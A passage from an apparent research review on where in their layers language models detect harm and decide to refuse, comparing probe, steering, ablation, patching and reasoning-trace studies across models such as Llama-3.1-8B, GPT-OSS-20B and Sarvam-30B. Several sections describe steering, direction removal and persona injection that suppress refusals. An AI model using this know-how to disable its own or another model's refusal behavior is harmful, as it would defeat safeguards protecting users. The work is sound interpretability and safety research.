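Attempts to replicate the harmfulness part of this view have had mixed results. In Qwen2.5-14B, Reblitz-Richardson flipped 33% of the model's judgments by steering along a harm direction. The corresponding effect in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared under a stricter control, so the study's causal claim rests on Qwen alone. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* found separate directions in GPT-OSS-120B, a larger reasoning model, for harm, refusal, and whether the written reasoning fits the prompt. The refusal direction separated the groups of prompts best,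 but steering with it gave brittle results. *HARC* (2026) also treats the harm and refusal directions as separable, and trains models to link them so that recognizing harm leads more reliably to refusal.

We can infer little about layers from these findings. The last tokens of the request and the template both pass through every layer, and attention in each layer can use the previous layer's output at earlier tokens. If layer 8 adds harm information at the end of the request, the template token can receive it in layer 9. Recognition and refusal could therefore be only one layer apart. To show that the gap is wide, researchers have to measure both layer by layer.

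### A gap of thirteen layers in GPT-OSS-20B

COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) reports the widest gap between recognizing harm and deciding to refuse. It studies GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many feed-forward blocks (experts) but sends each token through only a few of them. A probe distinguished harmful from harmless content with 91% accuracy by layer 7 of 24, a relative depth of 0.29. The refusal decision did not consolidate until around layer 20, or 0.83. The paper calls this 13-layer span the "knowing-acting gap".

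The study may place harm recognition too early if its probe relied partly on words typical of harmful prompts. COAI Research built paired prompts for the study, which should reduce this problem if the two prompts in each pair use similar vocabulary.

The claim that refusal is settled late needs more care, because the same study found that steering worked best at layers 12 to 17, where it could both suppress and produce refusals. Steering was harder in later layers and had no effect at the final layer. This pattern is consistent with refusal becoming gradually harder to change from about 0.7 of the model's depth. Layer 20 is then probably where this process ends, and defining the settling point as the layer where most of the steering effect is gone would give a lower number.

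COAI Research also has causal evidence that recognition alone doesn't produce a refusal. The team used an auxiliary network to break a layer's computation into interpretable parts, and found features that were active only on harmful prompts. Removing these features eliminated refusals, but the model kept answering harmless prompts when the team inserted the features into its processing, even at high strength. So the features are necessary for refusal in this model but not sufficient.

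That result seems to conflict with the steering experiments by Zhao's team, in which adding harm information made models refuse harmless requests. The experiments used different models, which could fully explain the conflict. Another possible explanation is that a direction taken from whole internal states captures more of what refusal requires than a handful of features does.

### Detection and writing in Sarvam-30B

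Sarvam-30B, the multilingual model in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, is also a mixture-of-experts model, and it writes out its reasoning before it answers. It has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. Refused and answered requests are furthest apart along the harm direction at layer 9, the peak mentioned earlier, but even there the separation is a modest 0.95 standard deviations.

The change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal is close to perpendicular to the harm direction, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer, so refusing is not simply a matter of amplifying the harm signal. The researchers then estimated how much each part of each layer contributes to the refusal word, using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the model. Nearly all of the estimated contribution came from layer 18, where the feed-forward part pushed toward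 refusal (+9.5) and the attention part pushed against it almost as strongly (−8.9).

These measurements are good evidence that detecting harm and writing the refusal are different computations, but weaker evidence that the model decides to refuse during the second. The change at layer 18 is large partly because the whole residual vector is unusually large there, according to the study. The harm direction comes from the request and the refusal direction from a later point in the generated text, so the difference in position could explain some of the mismatch between them. The gradient method estimates effects on a word, so it measures how the refusal is expressed rather than where it is decided.

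The researchers also added the harm direction at layer 10 and used the logit lens to track the probability of a refusal word through the later layers. At layer 10 the word became about five times as likely (a gain of 1.70 in natural-log units). The gain was still 1.62 at layer 12 but only 0.62 at layer 14, and at the output the word was less likely than without steering. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* takes this to mean that a single pass through the layers can't turn the detection of harm into a refusal.

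A simpler possible explanation is that the refusal word was too unlikely to begin with. Without steering, its log-probability at the output was −38.4, which is a probability of less than one in a trillion. A model about to write a reasoning trace is very unlikely to start with "Sorry", and a fivefold increase in so small a probability would not change that. When the researchers added the direction again at every generated token, refusals returned, but much less often when they added it above layers 11 and 12. They interpret this as a sign that the model settles the decision around those layers, which would leave layer 18 to determine the wording.

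The comparison between languages is a stronger argument for two stages. Sarvam-30B often refuses a request in English but answers it in an Indian language. At layer 11, the harm directions for English and the five Indian languages tested are nearly the same (cosine about 0.90), so the difference in behavior must come largely from something else. The model's use of experts suggests that the difference arises in later layers. Of the ten experts whose use tracks harm most closely in English, each Indian language shares five to seven at layer 11 but at most two at layer 18. Recognition may still account for part of the difference, since the English harm direction is about one and a half times as long as the others, and probes do about 7 percentage points better in English.

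### Attention carries the harm signal and MLPs write the refusal

The studies of GPT-OSS-20B and Sarvam-30B each focus on one model. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured 18 chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, along with their base versions. They asked which part of a layer supplies the harm information and which produces the refusal.

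They trained probes to detect harm information in what each attention block and each MLP adds to the residual stream. The probes on attention outputs scored higher than those on MLP outputs in all 36 models, by the widest margin in the early layers. Adding the early attention outputs to the stream also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, while adding the MLP outputs made almost no difference.

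For refusal, they converted the state $h$ at any point into scores $z$ for the words in the vocabulary, as the logit lens does, and compared a set of refusal words $\mathcal{R}$ with a set of compliance words $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}.$$

Weng and colleagues measure how much a component adds to refusal by taking the refusal score after its output joins the residual stream and subtracting the score before. They then subtract the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones, because a component that favors refusal words on every prompt isn't responding to harm. If an MLP raises the score by 3 on harmful prompts and by 1 on harmless ones, its final value is 2.

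By this measure, MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did in all 18 chat models. In the median model, 64% of the MLPs' positive contribution came from the last quarter of the layers. Six reasoning models showed a similar delay over the course of the generated text. Harm stayed detectable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs contributed little to refusal until the answer began, when they contributed a great deal.

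This is the broadest evidence for late refusal, but it is correlational. It also relies on the logit lens's assumption about the format of middle layers. If an MLP at layer 15 wrote "refuse this" in some internal format, it would score close to zero, and the method would attribute the refusal to a later MLP that merely translated the message into "Sorry". The team found that the MLPs favor refusal words over 16 comparable sets of other words by a factor of about 4. This confirms that the MLPs write refusal in particular, but it doesn't remove the bias toward late layers.

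### Undoing the effect of attention

Weng and colleagues also ran an intervention that doesn't depend on reading the middle layers. Using 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they replaced the output of several attention parts on the harmless prompt with their output on the harmful one. This made some models refuse more. They then repeated the replacement but reset the MLPs in certain higher layers to the values they had without it. If those MLPs turn the harm information from attention into a refusal, resetting them should undo the increase in refusals.

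| Model (without reasoning) | Refusals of 100 harmless prompts, undisturbed | After replacing attention outputs | After also resetting MLPs | Share of the internal effect removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 | 19% |

In three of the four models, resetting the MLPs removed most of the added refusals. In Qwen3.5-9B, replacing the attention outputs had not changed the replies, so there were no added refusals to remove. In a further test on separate prompts, resetting the MLPs in the higher layers removed between 27% and 83% of the effect, while resetting attention in the same layers removed at most 19% and in two models made the effect larger. These results show that the division of labor between attention and MLPs is causal, at least in three models.

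The layers involved, however, are not especially early or late. In the test on separate prompts, the team replaced attention outputs around the middle of both models, at layers 10 to 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 16 to 19 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. It reset MLPs at layers 22 and 23 in Llama and layers 20 to 23 in Qwen, which are 56% to 72% of the way through the models. These positions partly reflect the method, which looks for the earliest sustained refusal writing above the chosen attention layers.

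A control experiment suggests that the method is not the whole explanation. The team also reset MLPs picked at random from the higher layers. In Qwen3-8B, the random picks were layers 32, 33 and 35, near the top, and resetting them removed about 30% of the effect, less than half of what resetting the selected layers removed. If the last quarter of the model were mainly responsible for turning recognition of harm into refusal, resetting three of its layers would probably have removed more. In Gemma4-12B, though, resetting a random set that extended up to layer 45 removed nearly as much as resetting the selected set, so the process may be spread across more layers in that model.

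### A single later layer can reverse the answer

Li and Harris tested the second stage with FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B that skips some of the layers from 17 to 32. A probe at layer 16, before any layers are skipped, ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 95% of the time. But 62 of 200 harmful prompts got a harmful answer even though they still registered as harmful at layer 20.

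Those 62 cases show that recognizing harm and refusing don't always occur together, but they don't show why. To find out why, Li and Harris changed one layer at a time while keeping the prompt the same. When asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, the model refused if layer 21 ran and wrote the report if layer 21 was skipped. The probe at layer 16 had marked the request as clearly harmful.

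Skipping one later layer turned six refusals (about 3%) into harmful answers and left the other 170 unchanged. In one other case, running a layer that the model had skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal. This is causal evidence that the outcome can still change after layer 16, but it also suggests that no single later layer is decisive for most requests. That could be because the outcome was already settled, or because the remaining layers compensated for the missing one.

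In a second experiment, which had larger effects, Li and Harris gave the model jailbreak prompts and made it run one additional layer while it read them. Adding layer 18 or layer 20 cut harmful answers from 50% to 22%. Adding layer 23 cut them only to 47%, and adding layer 32 made no difference. Layers 18 and 20 are at 0.56 and 0.63 of the model's depth, close to where Weng's team found its MLPs. The result for layer 32 is harder to interpret, because forcing the model to run a layer changes nothing if the model was already running it.

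FlexiDepth also refuses less reliably than the Llama model it came from. On one set of jailbreak prompts, it gave harmful answers 42% of the time, against 8% for the Llama model. With refusal this weak, one extra layer might change whether FlexiDepth refuses a prompt, even where it would make no difference in the full model.

Li and Harris also report a test in the other direction. In a request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws, they replaced the last prompt token's state at layer 16 with the corresponding state from a request for a tutorial on exploiting them. The model began its reply by saying that it couldn't provide tutorials, then outlined the repair. A random replacement of the same size had no such effect. The transferred state affected refusal without changing the task, as expected under a two-stage view, though the test used only one pair of prompts.

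### Persona steering at layer 20

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) tests a late intervention on the persona that a model adopts. Zhong and Li extracted a direction for a compliant persona in Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers), and added it at layer 20 while the models processed 313 harmful requests. They then tried to restore refusal at a chosen layer, either by adding the refusal direction or by removing the persona direction.

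| Intervention | Requests refused, Llama-3.1-8B | Requests refused, Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Same, with refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Same, with refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Same, with persona removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Same, with persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
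| Same, with persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Same, with persona removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model first computes a refusal, and that persona controls at a late stage whether the refusal is expressed. The cosine between the persona and refusal directions is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona direction isn't just the refusal direction reversed. Removing a random direction at layer 22 did not restore refusal.

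However, the experiment's design accounts for some of the lateness. Removing the persona at layer 18 can't work, because it hasn't been added yet. Removing it at layer 20 undoes an addition made just before, so the refusal rate is almost certain to return to normal. Adding refusal at layer 14 also puts it below the layer where the opposing persona is added. If Zhong and Li had added the persona at layer 10, the "late" window might have moved down too.

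The results above layer 20 don't have this problem. In Llama, removing the persona direction two layers after its arrival still brought most refusals back, but removing it four layers after brought back only about half. Something between layers 20 and 24, at 0.63 to 0.75 of the depth, therefore affects whether the model refuses. Components there seem to read the persona direction and pass on its effect in another form, which removing the direction afterwards doesn't undo.

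In Llama, persona steering produced real compliance in 42% of replies and incoherent or only partly harmful text in 56%. Steering that disrupts that many replies may be overriding the ordinary processing that the two-stage view describes.

By Reblitz-Richardson's measurements, this same Llama model may have committed by layer 16. The two findings are compatible because commitment concerns only the model's information about harm, and strong steering along a different direction at layer 20 can still overturn the result. Persona steering therefore shows that refusal can be reversed late in the model, but not that the model is still computing whether to refuse.

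### Late layers and the wording of refusals

If commitment comes somewhat above the middle, the top layers should mostly affect how a refusal is worded. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) tested all 64 layers of a model by replacing the states of the last two prompt tokens with those from another run and measuring how far the scores for the first word of the reply moved toward that run's scores. The replacement had little effect through layer 24. Its effect then grew until about layer 51, or 0.80 of the depth, where it leveled off at 80% to 90% of the full difference. Because the test replaced the whole state, the plateau shows only that the state largely determines the first word by that layer. The model may have committed to refusing well before then.

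*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed a group of features related to dangerous content at different layers of Gemma-2-9B. Removing them at layer 31 of 42 changed the form of the refusals that remained. The model produced impersonal warnings, for example that sarin is highly toxic, instead of statements that it could not provide instructions.

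## The view that no single layer settles refusal

Some experiments suggest that models don't settle refusal at any particular depth, although the middle-layer and two-stage accounts both assume that they do. In several models, many layers contribute to refusal, and removing almost any one of them doesn't stop the model from refusing. In models that write out their reasoning before they reply, whether the model refuses can depend on what it happens to write, so the layers can't have settled this while processing the request.

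### Leaving out layer 12

Arditi and colleagues removed their refusal direction at every layer at once, so their result did not show which layers mattered. In a July 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B, an experimenter investigated this by calculating a separate refusal direction for each of the model's 32 layers. Layer 12 had the strongest effect in a sweep over single layers. Arditi and colleagues had also taken their direction from layer 12 in the older Llama-3-8B. The experimenter then compared three interventions on 100 harmful requests.

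| Direction removed | Requests no longer refused | Average refusal score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 12's direction, at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction, at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, except at layer 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

The few remaining "refusals" were errors in the keyword count. Since sparing layer 12 made no difference, the experimenter concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

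The result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. Whatever layer 12 adds to the residual stream carries over to layer 13, where the intervention removes layer 13's own direction. Each layer changes the stream only a little, so the two layers' directions are probably similar, and the removal at layer 13 would erase most of what layer 12 added. Sparing layer 12 might therefore have made little difference even if that layer had produced the whole refusal signal. A stronger test would spare a block of layers, such as 10 to 16, and check whether refusals return.

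If the scores are log-odds, as in the original work, the −3.67 for layer 12's direction means about a 2.5% chance that the reply opens with a refusal token, and the −0.98 for the layers' own directions means about 27%. Layer 12's direction thus suppressed refusal more strongly across the model. This would make sense if layer 12 gives the cleanest estimate of a signal that many layers share, whether or not the model decides to refuse there.

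In a 40-layer model, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that disabling attention in any single layer except the first left nearly all refusals in place. Disabling it in the first layer degraded the model's output in general. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) studied 24 open models of up to a trillion parameters and found that refusal was spread over more layers than early work had suggested, particularly in mixture-of-experts models.

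### Why testing one layer at a time can miss all of them

Suppose that layers 10, 14 and 18 of a model each add 3 to a refusal signal, and that layer 20 triggers a refusal if the total is at least 5. Removing any one contribution lowers the total from 9 to 6, so the model still refuses, and an experimenter who tests the layers one at a time would conclude that none of the three matters. Removing two leaves 3, and the model answers. If the experimenter removed layer 10's contribution first and then tested layers 14 and 18 one at a time, each would look decisive.

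In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied four models with about 2 to 24 billion parameters. They intervened on the outputs of individual attention components and MLPs instead of on the whole residual stream. When they intervened on a large set of components, leaving out any one barely changed the effect on refusal, but with smaller sets, leaving one out could noticeably weaken it.

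The final set was also not unique. At more than half of the steps, several parts were about equally dispensable, so the team repeated the search with random choices among them. In Phi-4-mini, eight parts appeared in the final set every time, and another nine appeared in only some runs. The sets' results were within three percentage points of each other. The same method applied to the same model can produce different lists of important layers, with no good reason to prefer one.

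### Later layers that make up for a missing one

Redundancy means an intact model has more of a signal than it needs. Self-repair is a second complication, in which later parts of the model may contribute differently once an earlier part is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in many later layers of several models, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

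Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation, in which the later parts don't react to the damage at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. The team varied the strength of the signal in those neurons and measured how much later components contributed to the correct answer. For most components, the contribution $E$ followed a straight line:

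$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when the signal has the value it would take for the opposite statement. The slope $\gamma$ is fixed for the component, and "own" is what the component contributes without the signal.

Suppose a component contributes 1 on its own and has a slope of −3. In the intact model, where the signal is 1, it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which counts against the correct answer. When an experimenter sets the signal to 0, it contributes +1. The component follows the same rule in both cases, and its contribution rises because the −3 term disappears with the signal, although the change can look like compensation. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of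 those slopes were negative.

If refusal works similarly, ablation experiments will tend to understate a layer's contribution, because later layers partly compensate for its removal. The understatement is probably smallest near the top of the model, where few layers remain to compensate, which could make late layers look more decisive than they are. Compensation by later layers could also help explain why Phi-4-mini still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests after Frank intervened on its gate head.

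The equation also implies that common ablation methods aren't interchangeable. Setting a neuron's activity to zero, replacing it with an average and replacing it with its value on another prompt all produce different values of $\lambda$, which can also vary from prompt to prompt. Two teams could therefore rank the same layers differently because they removed different amounts of signal. Applying this to refusal is an extrapolation, since Ahmad and colleagues studied a single true-or-false judgment, read from one token, and leave open whether their result holds when a model writes longer text.

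### When the model reasons before it replies

A chat model without written reasoning has to choose between "Sorry" and "Sure" at the start of its reply. A reasoning model first writes a passage of reasoning, called a trace, and each token of the trace takes another pass through all the layers. What the top layers compute at one step can affect the lower layers at the next step only through the token that the model writes. Software usually picks that token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Two runs on the same request therefore have identical internal states at every layer until the first token of the trace is picked, and can diverge from there.

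Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, used this randomness to test whether the trace affects refusal. They studied GPT-OSS-20B and three distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Two came from DeepSeek (R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B in the table), and the third was Qwen3-8B. For each of about 2,400 harmful or borderline requests, they generated five traces and then five replies from each trace. An automated grader scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

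If the model settles the outcome before it starts reasoning, replies to a given request should vary about as much within one trace as across all five, but if the trace affects the outcome, they should vary less within one trace. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores within one trace and across all five. It also lists the layers from which the team extracted its most effective refusal directions, using either the template tokens before the trace or the tokens in the trace.

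| Model | Total layers | Variation across all traces | Variation within one trace | Best layer, template tokens | Best layer, trace tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Llama-8B | 32 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 15 | 23 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 28 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 17 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 17 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 15 | 19 |

Fixing the trace reduced the variation by 38% to 49% in the distilled models and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. Some of this reduction comes from the small samples. If a model complies in one of 25 replies, the standard deviation is 0.20 across all the replies but averages only 0.08 within traces, even if the trace did not affect whether it complied. The averages for the distilled models could therefore overstate the effect considerably.

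Individual requests provide better evidence. For one request about identity theft, R1-Llama-8B produced five traces, with five replies from each. Three traces always led to a refusal, and the other two always led to compliance. If each reply were a separate coin flip, the replies would agree within every trace for only about one request in a million. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 requests with nearly this pattern in R1-Llama-8B, and at least 32 in GPT-OSS-20B. The model's internal states on the request were the same in every run, so no layer could have settled these outcomes before the model began to write.

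But such requests are a minority. GPT-OSS-20B refused so consistently that the team added 500 borderline requests to get mixed outcomes. When a model always refuses a request, the experiment can't show whether it decides before reasoning or its reasoning always leads to refusal.

For 32 of the requests whose outcome depended on the trace, the team cut the trace off after each sentence and had the model complete it ten times to find where the outcome became fixed. In R1-Llama-8B, the outcome often stopped varying after the first sentence. For the identity theft request, an opening sentence noting that someone was asking for this led to an average score of 0.00 over 15 completions. Another opening with almost the same meaning led to 0.98. Each opening had a similar effect in R1-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had trained on traces from the same larger model.

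In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually over the trace, which fits with Reblitz-Richardson having reversed the model's decisions by editing its reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without its function. But the models also differ in size, and the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

The best layers in the table lie between 0.47 and 0.63 of the way through the models at the template tokens, and between 0.64 and 0.79 at the tokens of the trace. In every model, the best layer is four to eight layers higher at the trace than at the template. The directions from the two sets of tokens mostly had low cosine similarity. The models may not decide to refuse at these layers, but a single refusal depth reported for one of these models would depend on which tokens the researcher used.

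### Refusal words disappear even when a refusal follows

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, used the logit lens to track how a distilled reasoning model predicts the first word of its trace across layers. They compared refusal openers such as "Sorry" and "I" with "Okay" and "Alright". In the last layers, "Okay" and "Alright" rose to the top of the predictions while the refusal words fell, whether the model eventually refused or gave a harmful answer. In one set of measurements, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 after layer 32 and "Alright" had 0.45, which left almost nothing for "I".

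A refusal word in the last layers is good evidence that a chat model without reasoning will refuse. In this model, the absence of a refusal word is almost no help in predicting the outcome, because the runs that end in refusal also begin with "Okay". No expression depth could therefore be measured at this token, even for a request that the model goes on to refuse. Similarly, adding the harm direction during a single pass did not make Sarvam-30B open with a refusal.

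Yang and colleagues describe the last layers as overriding the model's safety representations to start the reasoning. The model may instead have learned to open every reasoning trace with "Okay", before the point where it would refuse. This explanation doesn't require a conflict between safety and reasoning, and it better fits the runs that end in refusal.

Some evidence suggests that the first token also matters internally. The team projected each token's state onto refusal directions taken from ordinary chat models of the same families, and averaged the result over all layers. On harmful requests, the reasoning models' projections were well below the chat models' at the first generated token. Relative to the average strength of the signal, the gap ranged from 20% in the Qwen 7B pair to 189% in the Llama pair.

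This drop may partly reflect the models' choice of opening word. The researchers derived these directions from attention heads that they found by contrasting "Sure" with "I" as the first word, so a model that opens with "Okay" could score low for that reason alone. The Llama-based reasoning model also showed a drop on harmless requests. Because the measure averages over layers, it can't show at which depth the signal is lost.

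The interventions are more persuasive. When the team forced the trace to begin with the word "Safety", harmful answers fell from 37% to 4% in R1-Llama-8B and from 49% to 20% in R1-Qwen-7B. Adding the refusal direction only at the first generated token reduced them to 7% and 15%. So a small change at the start of the trace can determine whether the model refuses much later, which is consistent with what Yamaguchi and colleagues found about opening sentences.

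### A spread-out computation can still have an order

Defenders of the other two views can accept most of this evidence. In the invented model, layers 10, 14 and 18 each add 3 to the signal, and the model can refuse without any one of them. The signal still builds up until layer 20 uses it, and changing the signal after that no longer affects whether the model refuses. The model therefore commits at a well-defined depth, even though testing layers 10, 14 and 18 one at a time would suggest that none of them matters.

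It therefore matters whether an experiment removes one layer's contribution or changes the signal in the whole stream. The stream at layer 16 contains what all the lower layers have added, so replacing the harm information there bypasses any redundancy among them. Reblitz-Richardson's swaps in Llama-3.1-8B did this, so they are better evidence about commitment than ablating single layers or heads. They can still miss information that later layers collect from other tokens.

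Siu and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of structure. Between 28% and 48% of the attention parts and MLPs below the layer where they extracted the refusal direction were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the full effect. These parts lay in layers 4 to 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, 4 to 13 of 32 in Phi-4-mini, 6 to 18 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, and 8 to 16 of 40 in Mistral Small 3.2. None was above the midpoint, but the researchers didn't search above the extraction layer, so they couldn't have found parts near the top.

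Intervening on the remaining parts instead produced only 2% to 3% of the full effect in Gemma and Phi, but 18% in Mistral and 35% in Qwen. Refusal therefore seems fairly concentrated in Gemma and Phi and more redundant in Mistral and Qwen.

In later layers, the model seems to process content before wording. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* found that the features at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B relate to apologies, safety warnings and calls for help. An ablation at that layer reduced explicit refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%, but more than half of the lost refusals became deflections, in which the model changed the subject or the framing. Only 10% of replies were neither a refusal nor a deflection.

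The reasoning experiments are harder to reconcile with a fixed depth, because for some requests, whether the model will refuse is still undetermined when it starts to write. Within the forward pass that produces the decisive sentence, middle layers could still detect harm before later ones choose how to begin. Neither Yamaguchi and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested which layers are responsible at that point.

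A more decisive experiment would swap the harm information in the whole residual stream, at every token of the request, one layer at a time. If the swap stopped working within a band of two or three layers, at a similar depth for most requests, that would favor an orderly sequence. If its effect faded evenly from the first layer to the last, refusal would look spread out across layers. Researchers would need to plot each request separately, because sharp transitions at different depths average out to a gradual curve.

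For reasoning models, researchers could start by sampling many replies to each of a large set of ordinary harmful requests. Refusal rates strictly between 0% and 100% would show that the model often settles the outcome while writing. If the rates were 0% or 100%, researchers would need a second test, in which they keep a trace that led to refusal but remove the harm information from the request's tokens. If the model still refused, the written reasoning would be enough to produce the refusal. If it complied, refusal would still depend on what the layers had computed from the request.

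## Whether lenses, probes and interventions find the same depth

Researchers have applied nearly every method in use to one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and their estimates of where it decides to refuse range from layer 11 of 32 to the last layer or two. Most of these estimates must be wrong if they all locate the same event. But if they locate different events, researchers may disagree less about how models work than about what counts as deciding.

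Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from layer 12 of the older Llama-3-8B. Reblitz-Richardson swapped harm information in Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the model commits to its decision before layer 16. Three other studies also measured Llama-3.1-8B. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the model until they stopped refusing, then restored refusal by patching in states from the intact model. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer from which a classifier best predicts whether the model will refuse. *The Geometry of Refusal* (Ratnakar and Vats, 2026) is mainly about how easily users can get past refusal, but it also reports how far the hidden states for harmful and safe queries diverge at each depth.

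| Measurement | Source | Layer (of 32) | What the number dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best refusal direction | Arditi and colleagues | 12 (in Llama-3-8B) | The cleanest estimate of a harm or refusal signal |
| Rise of the refusal word under the tuned lens | Epifantsev and colleagues | 11 to 25 | The gradual formation of the reply's first word |
| Restoring refusal by patching | Lee and colleagues | 15 to 17 | A state that is sufficient for refusal |
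| Swapping harm information stops working | Reblitz-Richardson | Between 14 and 16 | Commitment |
| Best prediction of refusal | Howard and colleagues | 24 | The state from which the outcome is easiest to read |
| Spike in hidden-state divergence | Ratnakar and Vats | The last 5% | Probably the effect on the predicted words |

The results near the middle of the model are consistent with each other. If the model builds up its harm signal until about layer 12 and settles on refusing by layer 16, a direction should be easiest to extract around layer 12, and swapping harm information should stop working by layer 16. Patching the intact model's layer 16 state into a damaged copy should also restore refusal, because that state would already contain the refusal. Patching did work from about that depth, at layer 15 in one set of copies and at layer 17 on average in another. This agreement is fairly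 good evidence because the methods differ so much. The swap moves one component between two prompts in an intact model, while the patch moves the whole state between two versions of the model on the same prompt.

In the tuned-lens curve, the refusal word starts becoming more likely while a swap can still change the outcome, and it keeps becoming more likely for about nine layers after the swap stops working. The two results are compatible if a model can decide to refuse before it has finished choosing its first word.

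Howard and colleagues trained a classifier on each layer and chose layer 24 because its classifier predicted refusals best. This doesn't establish that the model decides at layer 24 either. Predictions can keep improving after the outcome is fixed, because the model's internal state increasingly resembles the reply it is about to give.

The spike in the final layers is harder to reconcile with the other results. The probes of Lee and colleagues separate harmful prompts from harmless ones very well at layer 9. Ratnakar and Vats, however, report almost no divergence for 95% of the model's depth, and their inference that Llama-3.1-8B processes harmful and safe queries identically until the very end can't be right as stated. The mismatch probably comes from their measure, KL divergence. It compares probability distributions, so hidden states must first be converted into them. If the conversion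 uses the model's own output step, a difference between two states counts only as far as it changes the predicted words. A harm signal that later layers use but that has little effect on those predictions would then score close to zero.

Most of the variation in depth estimates for this model therefore seems to come from the measurement methods. The remaining disagreement is about what the layers above 16 do. When Weng and colleagues reset MLPs at layers 22 and 23 of the same model, they undid part of the refusal signal they had induced in lower layers. Those later layers evidently still carry the refusal toward the output, even if new information about harm no longer matters at that depth.

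### How much of a probe's score comes from safety training

Lee and colleagues score their probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A probe can score well simply because the harmful and harmless prompts use different words. Researchers often compare harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark, with everyday instructions from Alpaca. A bag-of-words classifier, which sees only a prompt's words, separates those two sets with an AUROC of 0.992, so a probe's high score on them shows little. Lee and colleagues therefore drew 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a single dataset. On these, the words alone gave an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846, which left room for a probe of the model to do better.

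They also trained probes on base models, which have had no safety training. Each base model received the same tokens as its safety-trained counterpart, including the chat template, so only the weights differed. The ranges below cover four depths per model, from about 0.3 to 0.75.

| Model | Words alone | Base model | Safety-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.834–0.846 | 0.915–0.944 | 0.958–0.972 |
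| OLMo-2-7B | 0.834–0.846 | 0.907–0.944 | 0.946–0.976 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.834–0.846 | 0.931–0.943 | 0.961–0.972 |

At layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, ranking by the words alone puts about 16% of harmful and harmless pairs in the wrong order. Ranking by the base model's states gets 5.6% wrong, and ranking by the safety-trained model's states gets 2.8% wrong. Most of the improvement over the words alone therefore comes from pretraining, and safety training roughly halves the remaining mistakes. The proportions are similar at the other depths and in the OLMo models.

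A model that has never learned to refuse recognizes harm by layer 9, if recognizing harm means that harm is easier to read from the model's states than from the words of the request. Recognition in this sense is part of understanding what a request is about. Safety training adds little to it, between 0.026 and 0.043 AUROC. This gain was already present at the lowest layer tested in each model, and no layer below 9 was tested, so the depth where it begins is unknown.

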